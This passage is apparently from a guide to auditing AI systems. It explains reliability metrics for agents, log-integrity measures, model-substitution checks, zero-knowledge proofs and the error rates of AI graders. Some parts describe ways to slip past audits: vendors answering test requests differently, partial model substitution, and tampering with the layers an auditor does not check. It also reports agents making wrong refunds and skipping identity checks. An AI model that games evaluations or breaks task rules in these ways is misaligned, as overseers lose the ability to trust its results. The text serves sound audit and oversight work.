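If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, p̂ = 0.8 and its outcome consistency on that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The score is 0.04 for two or three successes and 1 for none or five. Over many runs, the steady agent from the start of this section would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64.

With few runs, the score is too high on average. For an agent with true success rate p and K runs, the expected score is

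(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because chance sometimes produces four or five matching results. It averages 0.33 with three runs and 0.1 with ten, so scores from audits with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. An auditor can remove the bias from the average by computing (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. For five runs, this turns 0.2 into 0.

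Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but outcome consistency is only partly independent. An agent with 90% accuracy cannot score below 0.64, whereas an agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. The formula has also changed. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the first version gave zero to any task with both successes and failures, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. Four outside readers noticed the mistake. Outcome-consistency scores in the early preprint use the old formula.

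### Robustness

If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their instructions, its prompt robustness is 72/80 = 0.90. The ratio compares only totals, so an agent still gets a perfect score if rewording makes it fail eight tasks it had solved and solve eight it had failed. For the résumé screener, the auditor could also report the flip rate from the paired-input test, using two wordings of the same résumé instead of two names.

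A robustness score also depends on how severely the auditor disrupts the system. In the Princeton study, 20% of tool calls triggered a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. According to the published pseudocode, the test software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so the agent would have met an error on only about 2% of calls. This may partly explain why most models scored close to 1 on this metric.

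### Predictability

Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence helps users decide when to trust it. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The calibration error applies the banded check used for screening scores to these answers:

Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in band b − average confidence in band b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N the total. An agent that claims 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time has an error of 0.35 in that band.

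An agent can be well calibrated and still give no warning of its failures. If the erratic agent always reports 90% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier metric combines both properties:

1 − (1/N) Σ (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The erratic agent gets 0.91. The steady agent could in principle reach 1, by reporting full confidence on the tasks it solves and none on the others.

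The Brier metric rises with accuracy too. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence is as well calibrated and as uninformative as the erratic agent, yet it gets only 0.75. It is therefore useful to compare an agent's score with the score it would get by always reporting its average accuracy. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% on simulated customer-service tasks and a Brier metric of 0.844. Reporting 79.5% every time would have scored 0.837, so the model's own confidence ratings raised its score by only 0.007.

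### Safety

The safety dimension multiplies how often violations happen by how bad they are:

safety = 1 − (violation rate × average severity of violations).

An AI grader reads the record of each task and looks for violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, so the result depends on the grader's accuracy. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, and a task's severity is that of its worst violation. GPT-5.5 violated a rule on 6.4% of the customer-service tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on those tasks, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96.

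Rabanser and colleagues propose treating safety as a hard limit and keep it out of the overall score, because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes catastrophic harm on 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three dimensions averaged 0.80, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85.

The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. An auditor who sets a limit on this score should set a separate limit for high-severity violations.

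### What the 15-model study found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers kept 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They planned to run each task five times under identical conditions, and then with five rewordings, with tool faults, and with changed data formats. The rewordings imitated real users' typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

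Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The dimensions also moved differently:

- Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.
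- Most models coped well with tool faults and format changes, while sensitivity to rewording varied widely.
- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.
- Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Accuracy can rise without a clear change in consistency. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for GPT-5.2, against 79.5% and 0.829 for GPT-5.5. The study planned five runs of each task, but these figures fit three, which would mean 47 successes in 78 runs for GPT-5.2 and 62 for GPT-5.5. If so, all three runs agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.2 and on 21 for GPT-5.5, a difference too small to show that consistency changed.

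Across both benchmarks, the least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded only 17% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.71. Its overall reliability score was 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the best agent. A reader who saw only the reliability scores would have little idea how much these agents differ in accuracy, so Rabanser and colleagues want developers to report both.

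### Objections and replies

Critics can question the equal weights in the overall score, since GPT-5.5 ranks sixth overall but second on predictability. The researchers accept that the metrics and weights involve judgement and invite users to change them. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that they chose the metrics before running any experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice. This protects the choice of metrics from that bias, but a formula can still be wrong, as the later correction shows.

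They concede that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of what agents do. They also tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and say another scaffold could produce a different reliability profile. They plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. For an auditor, a model's published score is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses the same model in other software.

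Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. The researchers reply that users can leave out a metric that conflicts with their purpose. In an audit, that choice belongs in the plan, along with the choice of fairness metric.

A more basic objection is that accurate enough models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a 100% accurate model would be consistent, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. In the post, they estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their early results reached full reliability within three years, but they doubt it because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard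 as the step from 90% to 99%. The study's data cannot settle whether that forecast is right.

### From scores to claims

NIST defines reliability as operation without failure, and engineers usually express this as a probability. The twelve metrics don't estimate that probability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an AI agent or what range of tasks it will face, and they present their metrics as a working substitute.

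Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that each audit should fill those gaps for the system being audited. They say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They add two dimensions to the original four: recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure) and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the system over time). They would also count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and refers the case to a person. Under that rule, a screener that referred every résumé would never fail, so the auditor should also report the referral rate.

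Failure counts need a denominator, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues analysed reports of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 such events and Zoox 58, but Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but the trend was not distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for how unevenly the events were spread. For the screener, the natural denominator is applications, because thirty wrong rejections would be a much more serious problem among 200 applications than among 20,000.

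Robustness claims need the same precision. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that a robustness claim should name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the change in conditions, and the result that counts as acceptable. For the screener, the claim might read, "The current version gives the same decision on at least 98% of résumés when the applicant submits a PDF instead of a Word file." Passing a test of that claim would not show how the screener handles scanned paper résumés. The researchers drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of their ratings, and their responses led the researchers to add a requirement about components from outside suppliers. The researchers have not yet tested whether the requirements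 improve real audits.

An auditor can avoid arguing over how to weight the metrics by not averaging them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps the metrics separate and calls for a minimum result on each, fixed before the runs begin. A screener's excellent calibration could not then make up for contradictory decisions on the same résumé.

Reliability results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its policies change. If the screener's vendor replaced the model in September, the employer could not rely on consistency figures from August.

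## Which numbers stand in for verifiability?

Verifiability is the degree to which someone other than the company can check a claim. For example, an outside auditor can use the screener's August consistency figures in October only with evidence that the vendor has not replaced the model since. Researchers were already looking for ways to support "verifiable claims" about AI in 2020, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*.

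Whether a claim about a system can be verified depends on the claim and the available evidence, not on whether the system is fair. The same evidence can be enough to check one claim but not another. For example, an auditor with a complete log of a hiring screener's decisions and applicants' groups can check the screener's impact ratio, but not whether it finds the best candidates.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) separately assesses each claim about an investment agent in a simulated market. It gives each claim its own evidence, a verdict (supported, unsupported, unresolved or not evaluated) and a statement of where the claim holds. The evidence supported the claim that the component generating market scenarios was losing value, but did not settle whether the component that detects market conditions mattered. It did not support the claim that the agent's built-in check certifies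 good decisions, and bypassing that check had no visible effect on results. A single verifiability score for the agent would have hidden these differences.

Auditors can put numbers on four kinds of evidence: how many results they can reproduce, how complete and tamper-resistant the logs are, whether the deployed model is the one they audited, and how likely a false claim is to pass a proof check.

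### Reproducing results

To measure the reproduction rate, the auditor draws results from the log, reruns the tool on the same inputs, and calculates the share that match within a stated margin. If 485 of 500 logged decisions match, the rate is 97%. For scores, the margin might be 0.02. A logged score of 0.41 and a rerun score of 0.39 would then match, but with a cut-off of 0.40 they lead to opposite decisions about the applicant. The report should therefore state whether the rate refers to scores or decisions.

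The tool's randomness limits the reproduction rate. If the screener passes an applicant with a probability of 0.9 on each run, two runs agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. For such applicants, a reproduction rate of 82% is therefore no reason to doubt the log, but a rate of 60% is. The auditor can estimate the expected rate by running unchanged inputs repeatedly, as in a paired-input test.

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even with a fixed random seed and a "temperature" of zero, which makes the model choose the likeliest next word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a large study in which this happened, although evaluators often assume that these settings guarantee identical outputs. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally a word in the output. Servers also process several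 users' requests together in a batch, and according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a change in the batch can change the result. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies the software that runs the model as another cause. An auditor with different equipment might therefore fail to reproduce an accurate log.

A company can prevent much of this variation. *BlockLock* (2026) ran the same requests ten times alongside different companion requests and counted how many pairs of runs had identical outputs. Every pair matched with fixed batching, while the match rate with standard batching depended on the dataset. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and one differing run affects nine of them, so pairwise agreement can be 80% when nine of the ten outputs are the same. Reports should state whether they give pairwise agreement or the share of identical outputs.

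Exact matching is often too strict for text. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) supports comparing outputs by meaning, so that two differently worded summaries of a résumé could count as a match. It also found that an evaluation's conclusions could change just because the researchers used a different set of repeated outputs. Auditors should therefore try to reproduce any conclusion they plan to publish, as well as the individual results.

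### Complete and intact logs

Rerunning the tool does not help if the log omits the disputed decision. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven quantities for judging whether a log can support a conclusion about what an agent did.

Suppose the screener works as an agent and handles one application in ten steps, grouped into five phases. It reads the résumé, scores it, scores it again after an error, obtains approval for a rejection, and emails the applicant. All ten steps are relevant to the employer's rules. The log records the time, tool, input and output for every step, but not the person or program that authorised it. It also doesn't mark the three steps of the second scoring as a retry.

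| Quantity | Calculation | This log | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant actions with an entry / all relevant actions | 10/10 = 100% | At least 95% | Yes |
| Record fidelity | Average share of the necessary details that the log has for each recorded action | 4/5 = 80% | At least 75% | Yes |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases that the auditor can identify / all phases | 4/5 = 80% | At least 75% | Yes |
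| Gap burden | Total steps (or time) in the unidentified phases | 3 steps | At most 2 | No |
| Policy decidability rate | Rules that the auditor can decide from the log / all rules | 3/4 = 75% | 100% | No |
| Attribution completeness | Actions with a full chain of responsibility / all relevant actions | 0/10 = 0% | At least 90% | No |
| Integrity strength | Protection against changes, from level 0 to level 3 | Level 2 | At least level 2 | Yes |

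A log must meet all seven thresholds, so this one fails. The thresholds are invented for the example. Nian and colleagues leave them to each deployment and offer no method for setting them.

Most of the trouble comes from one missing detail, which is who approved each rejection. One of the employer's four rules requires a recruiter to approve every rejection. The log records an approval but not its source, so the auditor cannot tell whether it came from a recruiter or another program. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits a detail that a rule depends on, no number of entries makes the rule decidable. Record fidelity is a poor indicator of this problem because it is an average that treats all details alike. It is safer to write down the rules first and then check that the log contains the details each one requires.

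Phase coverage and gap burden can also diverge. A log that misses one phase in ten has 90% coverage whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand.

The integrity levels describe how hard it is to alter the log unnoticed. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 uses hashes, which are short strings calculated from data. Changing the data changes its hash. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next. An employer who controls the whole log could still recalculate every later hash, unless an outsider holds a copy of a recent one. Level 3 adds digital signatures that a third party can check, but a signature doesn't show that the log was accurate before it was signed.

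The auditor cannot get the denominators, the total numbers of relevant actions, from the log alone and needs another source, such as the email server's record of rejections sent. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in phase coverage, because a missing phase may never have happened or the system may have failed to record it. Their framework also covers only rules that a computer can check, such as "a recruiter approves every rejection", which excludes rules like "reject nobody who could do the job".

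Good logging need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report that a system that intercepts each action and writes a signed record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, although it did not capture the full chain of responsibility. Missing information is hard to recover afterwards. When they removed all the agents' names from a jointly written text, a method that hides signals in each agent's wording traced only 22% to 24% of the text to the right agent. These results come from the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet used all the measures together in a complete audit of one system.

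### Whether the deployed model is the audited one

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues of online services that offer Llama, a family of models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A third of the services deviated from those weights.

The most direct check compares a hash of the deployed model file with a hash of the audited one. The instructions, the cut-off and the software settings also affect a screener's decisions, so the auditor should hash those too. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) lists other evidence, including challenge questions, statistical fingerprints of the outputs, and secure hardware. Many of these methods require access that users of online services do not have.

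An auditor who sees only a service's outputs can test statistically whether they come from the advertised model, but the test must allow for legitimate differences in set-up. Providers choose the temperature, hidden instructions and software, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore presumes a service honest if any legitimate set-up of the advertised model could have produced its answers. Because this test can only detect violations, a pass does not prove that the service uses the advertised model. The audit report should give the test's false-alarm rate and its power to detect a stated level of substitution.

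Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a vendor sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, 100 test requests have a 99.4% chance of reaching that model at least once. But only about five of the answers will come from it, which is barely enough to change the overall pattern. The auditor also has to consider whether the vendor recognises test requests and answers them differently.

### Commitments

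A cryptographic commitment binds a company to one model without revealing it. In the simplest version, the company calculates a hash of the model's weights and publishes it. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, but if the company later reveals a file, anyone can check whether it matches the hash. The company cannot swap in another file, because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

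A company can also commit to a model in a way that lets it later reveal one part and keep the rest secret. For a model with 32 layers (the successive stages of its calculation), the company hashes each layer, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it publishes. To show that a layer belongs to the committed model, it reveals that layer and five other hashes. The auditor uses them to recalculate the final hash and checks that it matches the published one.

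A company could publish a commitment to one model and run another. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence that the committed model produced a particular answer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard illustration, Alice has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Bob hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Bob is confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

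That one-in-a-million chance measures the strength of the proof. Cryptographers call the chance that the checker accepts a false claim the soundness error, and it corresponds to the chance of a false pass in a compliance test.

To prove a claim about an AI model, the company turns the model's calculation into equations and encodes the steps so that one false step corrupts almost the whole encoding. Checking a few random points will then almost certainly reveal the error. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies such proofs to training, the auditor can confirm that the committed weights satisfy the claim but learns nothing else about the weights or the intermediate calculations.

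Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves a language model's answers one layer at a time:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The auditor supplies an input, such as a résumé.
3. The company runs the model and commits to the output of every layer.
4. For each layer, the company proves that the output follows from the layer's input and the committed weights.
5. The auditor checks every proof, checks that each layer starts from the previous layer's output, and checks that the last output matches the answer.

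For a model with 32 layers, Wang puts the chance of accepting a false answer at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. The 32 layers and the input and output stages make 34 parts. Each part can fail in three ways, and Wang assumes that each failure has a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

That figure holds only if certain mathematical problems remain hard to solve. Wang notes that the method would not withstand a quantum computer. Conventional cryptography can also fail. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses matter for proofs like Wang's. Auditors should report the assumptions behind a proof as well as its error.

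The proof also shows only that the committed model gave this answer to this input. The model may still be unfair, and the employer may have altered the résumé before submitting it. Proofs for all 400 applications in the auditor's original sample would leave the interval for the impact ratio at 0.54 to 1.05, because they don't reduce sampling error.

Proofs can cover broader questions if the company commits to both its training data and its weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the company first makes these commitments and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask for a calculation on the committed material, such as the share of women in the training data, and receive the answer with a proof.

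### What proofs cost

Wang's largest measured proof of a complete layer took 94 seconds, for a model much narrower than GPT-2. For the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, Wang projects about 14 minutes per answer, or two minutes with 12 graphics processors in parallel. Current models are far larger. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters and instead proposes secure hardware that can attest to the program it ran. This gives a weaker mathematical guarantee because the auditor has to trust the hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers, and says the technique still needs research and development.

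*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the computation needed for proofs at 1,000 to 10,000 times that needed to run the model. If the screener takes two seconds per résumé, proving all 20,000 decisions would take between 15 months and 13 years on the same equipment. Proving 200 of them would take between five and 46 days. Commitments need far less computation. In the same study, committing to a trace of the model's internal activity with each answer added an overhead of at most 2.1%. An employer could therefore commit to every decision as it happens and prove only those the auditor later samples.

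### Checking some of the layers

An auditor can also save time by checking only some layers of each answer. If the auditor picks s of the L layers at random in each of r runs, the chance of catching tampering that affects the same layer every time is at least

1 − (1 − s/L)^r.

If a company has altered one of a model's 32 layers, checking 8 layers chosen at random for each run gives a 25% chance of detecting the change in one run. After ten runs, the chance is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%, and 17 runs are enough for 99%. If the company has replaced the whole model, every layer is likely to differ, and a single run should detect the replacement.

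The formula applies only if the auditor makes a new random choice of layers for each run, after the company has committed to its layer outputs. Otherwise the company can tamper with the layers the auditor will skip. Wang also suggests starting with the layers that influence the output most, but a company that can predict this order can also tamper with the skipped layers.

Partial checking can take more work than a full check. Checking eight layers in each of ten runs takes 80 layer checks. Checking every layer of one run takes only 32 and almost certainly catches persistent tampering. Partial checking makes more sense when the auditor has little time for each decision but wants to check many. Tampering that affects only one decision and is confined to one layer still has a 75% chance of escaping an eight-layer check.

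### Interactive proofs for rates

Most audit claims concern a rate across many cases, such as the share of women whom the screener selects. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study how an auditor can check a rate while leaving most of the evaluation to an untrusted company, in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. In the simplest method, the auditor draws a sample, the company reports the result for each case in it, and the auditor compares the average with the claimed rate. The auditor then re-evaluates a few randomly chosen cases from the sample.

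Suppose the company reports that 35% of 2,000 applicants passed when the true figure is 30%. Each result is a yes or a no, so at least 100 of the reported results, or 5%, must be false. If the auditor checks 59 cases at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. If the discrepancy is 2.5 points, the auditor needs 119 checks for the same chance. By contrast, an auditor working alone needs about 320 evaluations to estimate a rate of 30% to within 5 points with 95% confidence, and about 1,290 to estimate it to within 2.5 points.

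Couteau and colleagues use g for the gap between the error an auditor accepts in a claim and the error the auditor must catch. If a claimed rate may be wrong by 1 point but the auditor wants to catch errors above 6 points, g is 0.05. The number of evaluations the auditor must run grows in proportion to 1/g with the company's help and 1/g² without it, so halving the gap doubles the number with help and quadruples it without. Part of the gap must also allow for sampling error, so a full audit needs more than 59 checks.

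Honest disagreement complicates the method. If the evaluation involves judgement, such as whether an applicant was qualified, the auditor and the company might disagree on 1% of cases. The auditor would find at least one mismatch in the 59 checks 45% of the time, even if the company had reported honestly. Couteau and colleagues offer a protocol that tolerates disagreement as long as the gap is more than twice the average disagreement.

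How many evaluations that protocol saves depends on the size of the gap. For a gap of 5 points, 1% disagreement and a 5% error limit, its formulas require about 7,300 evaluations by the auditor, compared with about 8,200 for an auditor working alone under a similarly cautious calculation. For a gap of 1 point and 0.1% disagreement, the figures are about 20,600 and 115,000. The formulas guarantee the error limit and may overstate what an auditor needs in practice, but an auditor should still run them with the audit's own values before assuming that an interactive proof will save work.

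Checking a fairness claim requires several rates. Demographic parity requires four: the share of all applicants who are women, the share who are women and pass, and the same two for men. Equalised odds requires eight. Errors in these rates matter more for small groups, so claims about small groups take more work to check.

The company's help reduces the number of evaluations the auditor must run, but not the number of real cases to collect. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor still needs a fresh sample whose size grows with 1/g², unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%. With computer-generated cases, the auditor doesn't need to collect real ones, and many auditors can reuse one set of the company's results if the company commits to a model before anyone draws the cases. However, the proof then applies to the generated cases. If their distribution differs from that of real applicants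 by 2 percentage points, an overall selection rate can be wrong by up to 2 points, but the rate for a group that makes up 10% of the generated applicants can be wrong by up to 20 points.

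## How far can the audit's own labels and graders be trusted?

An outsider can prove which answer a screener gave without knowing whether it was right. In an audit, a grader (a person or AI model) labels each output as right, wrong or a violation. True positive rates depend on labels of who was qualified, an agent's success rate depends on an answer key, and the safety scores in the 15-model reliability study depend on an AI grader.

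The grader's mistakes affect all of these numbers, and a larger sample does not remove them. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of compliant cases will do so whether it grades 200 cases or 20,000. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that extra tasks only make a biased result more precise.

### Errors in an answer key

People can get labels badly wrong too. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test used in the 15-model study. In one task, the airline's policy allowed compensation for a delay only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate. In another, the key accepted only one order of three steps, although the policy allowed several. The instructions for 31 of the 50 simulated customers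 also lacked necessary detail.

The Amazon researchers corrected the keys and the instructions and retested three models. GPT-5 went from last to first, with its success rate rising from 45.3% to 78.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen3's from 49.3% to 58.5%.

Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of the 50 tasks out of their main results because of such errors. They also compared agents' scores on all 50 tasks with their scores on the remaining 26. Accuracy was higher on the 26 clean tasks, and predictability improved more than any other reliability dimension, mainly because calibration was better. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. For example, if an agent always reports 90% confidence and solves 90% of tasks, its true calibration error is zero. If the key wrongly marks a third of its successes as failures,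 its measured accuracy falls to 60% and its measured calibration error rises to 0.30.

Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the clean tasks. This is unsurprising for consistency, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times gets a perfect consistency score even if the answer key is wrong and all five attempts are marked as failures.

### Agreement beyond chance

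Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also checked the 50 tasks, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, and learned of the Amazon review only after finishing. They judged 25 tasks faulty. When they excluded those tasks, the rate at which an agent succeeded five times in a row, averaged over 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two teams' verdicts compare as follows.

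| | Amazon: faulty | Amazon: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues: faulty | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Kirgis and colleagues: sound | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The teams agreed on 41 of 50 tasks, or 82%. But two teams that labelled tasks at random, at these same overall rates, would also agree on many of them. They would both say "faulty" 0.50 × 0.48 = 24% of the time and both say "sound" 0.50 × 0.52 = 26% of the time, for a total of 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the most it could:

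κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values above 0.6 "substantial".

Correcting for chance matters most when violations are rare. If two graders each flag 10 of 200 cases but share only two of those flags, they agree on 92% of cases, yet κ is only 0.16. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a similar gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement among AI graders. The graders agreed fairly well on whether a model had refused a request and much less on whether its answer was culturally sensitive.

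That study also found that graders were reasonably consistent with themselves even when they disagreed with each other. To measure this self-consistency, called test-retest agreement, an auditor has the same grader label the same cases twice, then calculates the share of matching labels or their kappa. If a grader changes 10% of its yes-or-no labels on the second pass, at least 5% of its labels across both passes are wrong, because one label in each conflicting pair must be. High agreement doesn't show that errors are rare, since a grader can make the same mistake both times.

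### Why high agreement does not show that labels are right

Two graders can also share a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for faulty tasks as well, and both models flagged 29 of the 50. The researchers had judged at least six of those 29 sound. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a GPT-based grader may give high scores to clinical text from another GPT model because neither can recognise certain errors.

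Errors shared by the labels and the audited model can change the verdict of a fairness audit. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) audited a model that outlines bones and discs in neck scans. They scored its outputs on 76 scans against experts' outlines and against those of a second model trained on some of the same expert labels. None of the 63 tests for differences by sex, race or age was significant with the experts' outlines, but 11 were significant with the second model's, all for age.

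With machine-made labels, the difference in median scores between the best and worst age groups fell from 2.7 points to 0.6 on a 100-point scale. But the two models were so similar that scores within each group varied only about a quarter as much, which made even this small gap statistically significant. Juni and colleagues consider both gaps clinically negligible, and recommend that auditors report a gap's size and the source of the labels, as well as whether the gap is significant.

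Kappa can't rule out this kind of false alarm. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated biased AI graders in comparisons where no true difference existed. With yes-or-no labels and a kappa of 0.81 between the grader and humans, tests found a difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. For ratings on a five-point scale, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason, as in the neck-scan study, is that less random noise makes a small systematic bias easier to detect, and the test can't distinguish that bias from a real difference.

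### Correcting for known error rates

Kappa combines missed violations and false alarms into one number, but an auditor needs to measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of compliant cases that it leaves unflagged. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 τ-bench tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty (92% sensitivity), but also 12 of the 25 they considered sound (52% specificity). An auditor who relied on GPT-5 would have reported that 70% of the tasks were faulty instead of 50%.

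If the auditor knows both error rates, a formula that epidemiologists developed for medical tests can correct the result. The share of cases that the grader flags follows the same formula as a tool's selection rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

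Suppose the résumé screener writes a reason for each rejection, and a violation is a reason that the résumé contradicts. An AI grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of the reasons. The corrected violation rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Among 1,000 reasons, the grader would catch about 32 of 35 violations and wrongly flag about 48 of the 965 compliant reasons. Most of its flags are therefore false, although it grades about 95% of the reasons correctly.

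*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. The switch happens at a true rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is one third for this grader.

The auditor normally has to estimate the error rates from cases that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Let p be the observed rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of AI-graded cases, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of human-labelled violations and compliant cases. Writing se for sensitivity and sp for specificity, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

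[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)².

If the AI grader labels 2,000 reasons, the uncorrected 8% has a margin of error of only 1.2 points, and the interval excludes the true rate of 3.5%. Correcting the rate using human labels for 200 compliant cases and 50 violations gives a margin of 3.7 points. Having the AI grade 20,000 reasons instead of 2,000 would reduce that margin only to 3.5 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 200 labelled compliant cases, so the auditor should have people label more of them.

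The correction works poorly with a weak grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so the result becomes unstable when that value is small. If the grader reports no violations, the formula returns zero or less, however many violations the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI grader that caught only about a fifth of the problem types in a deployed transaction agent, and concluded that the true rate cannot be inferred from a reported rate of 0% without human labels.

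### What AI graders get wrong

Measured error rates vary too much between tasks for an auditor to borrow them from another study:
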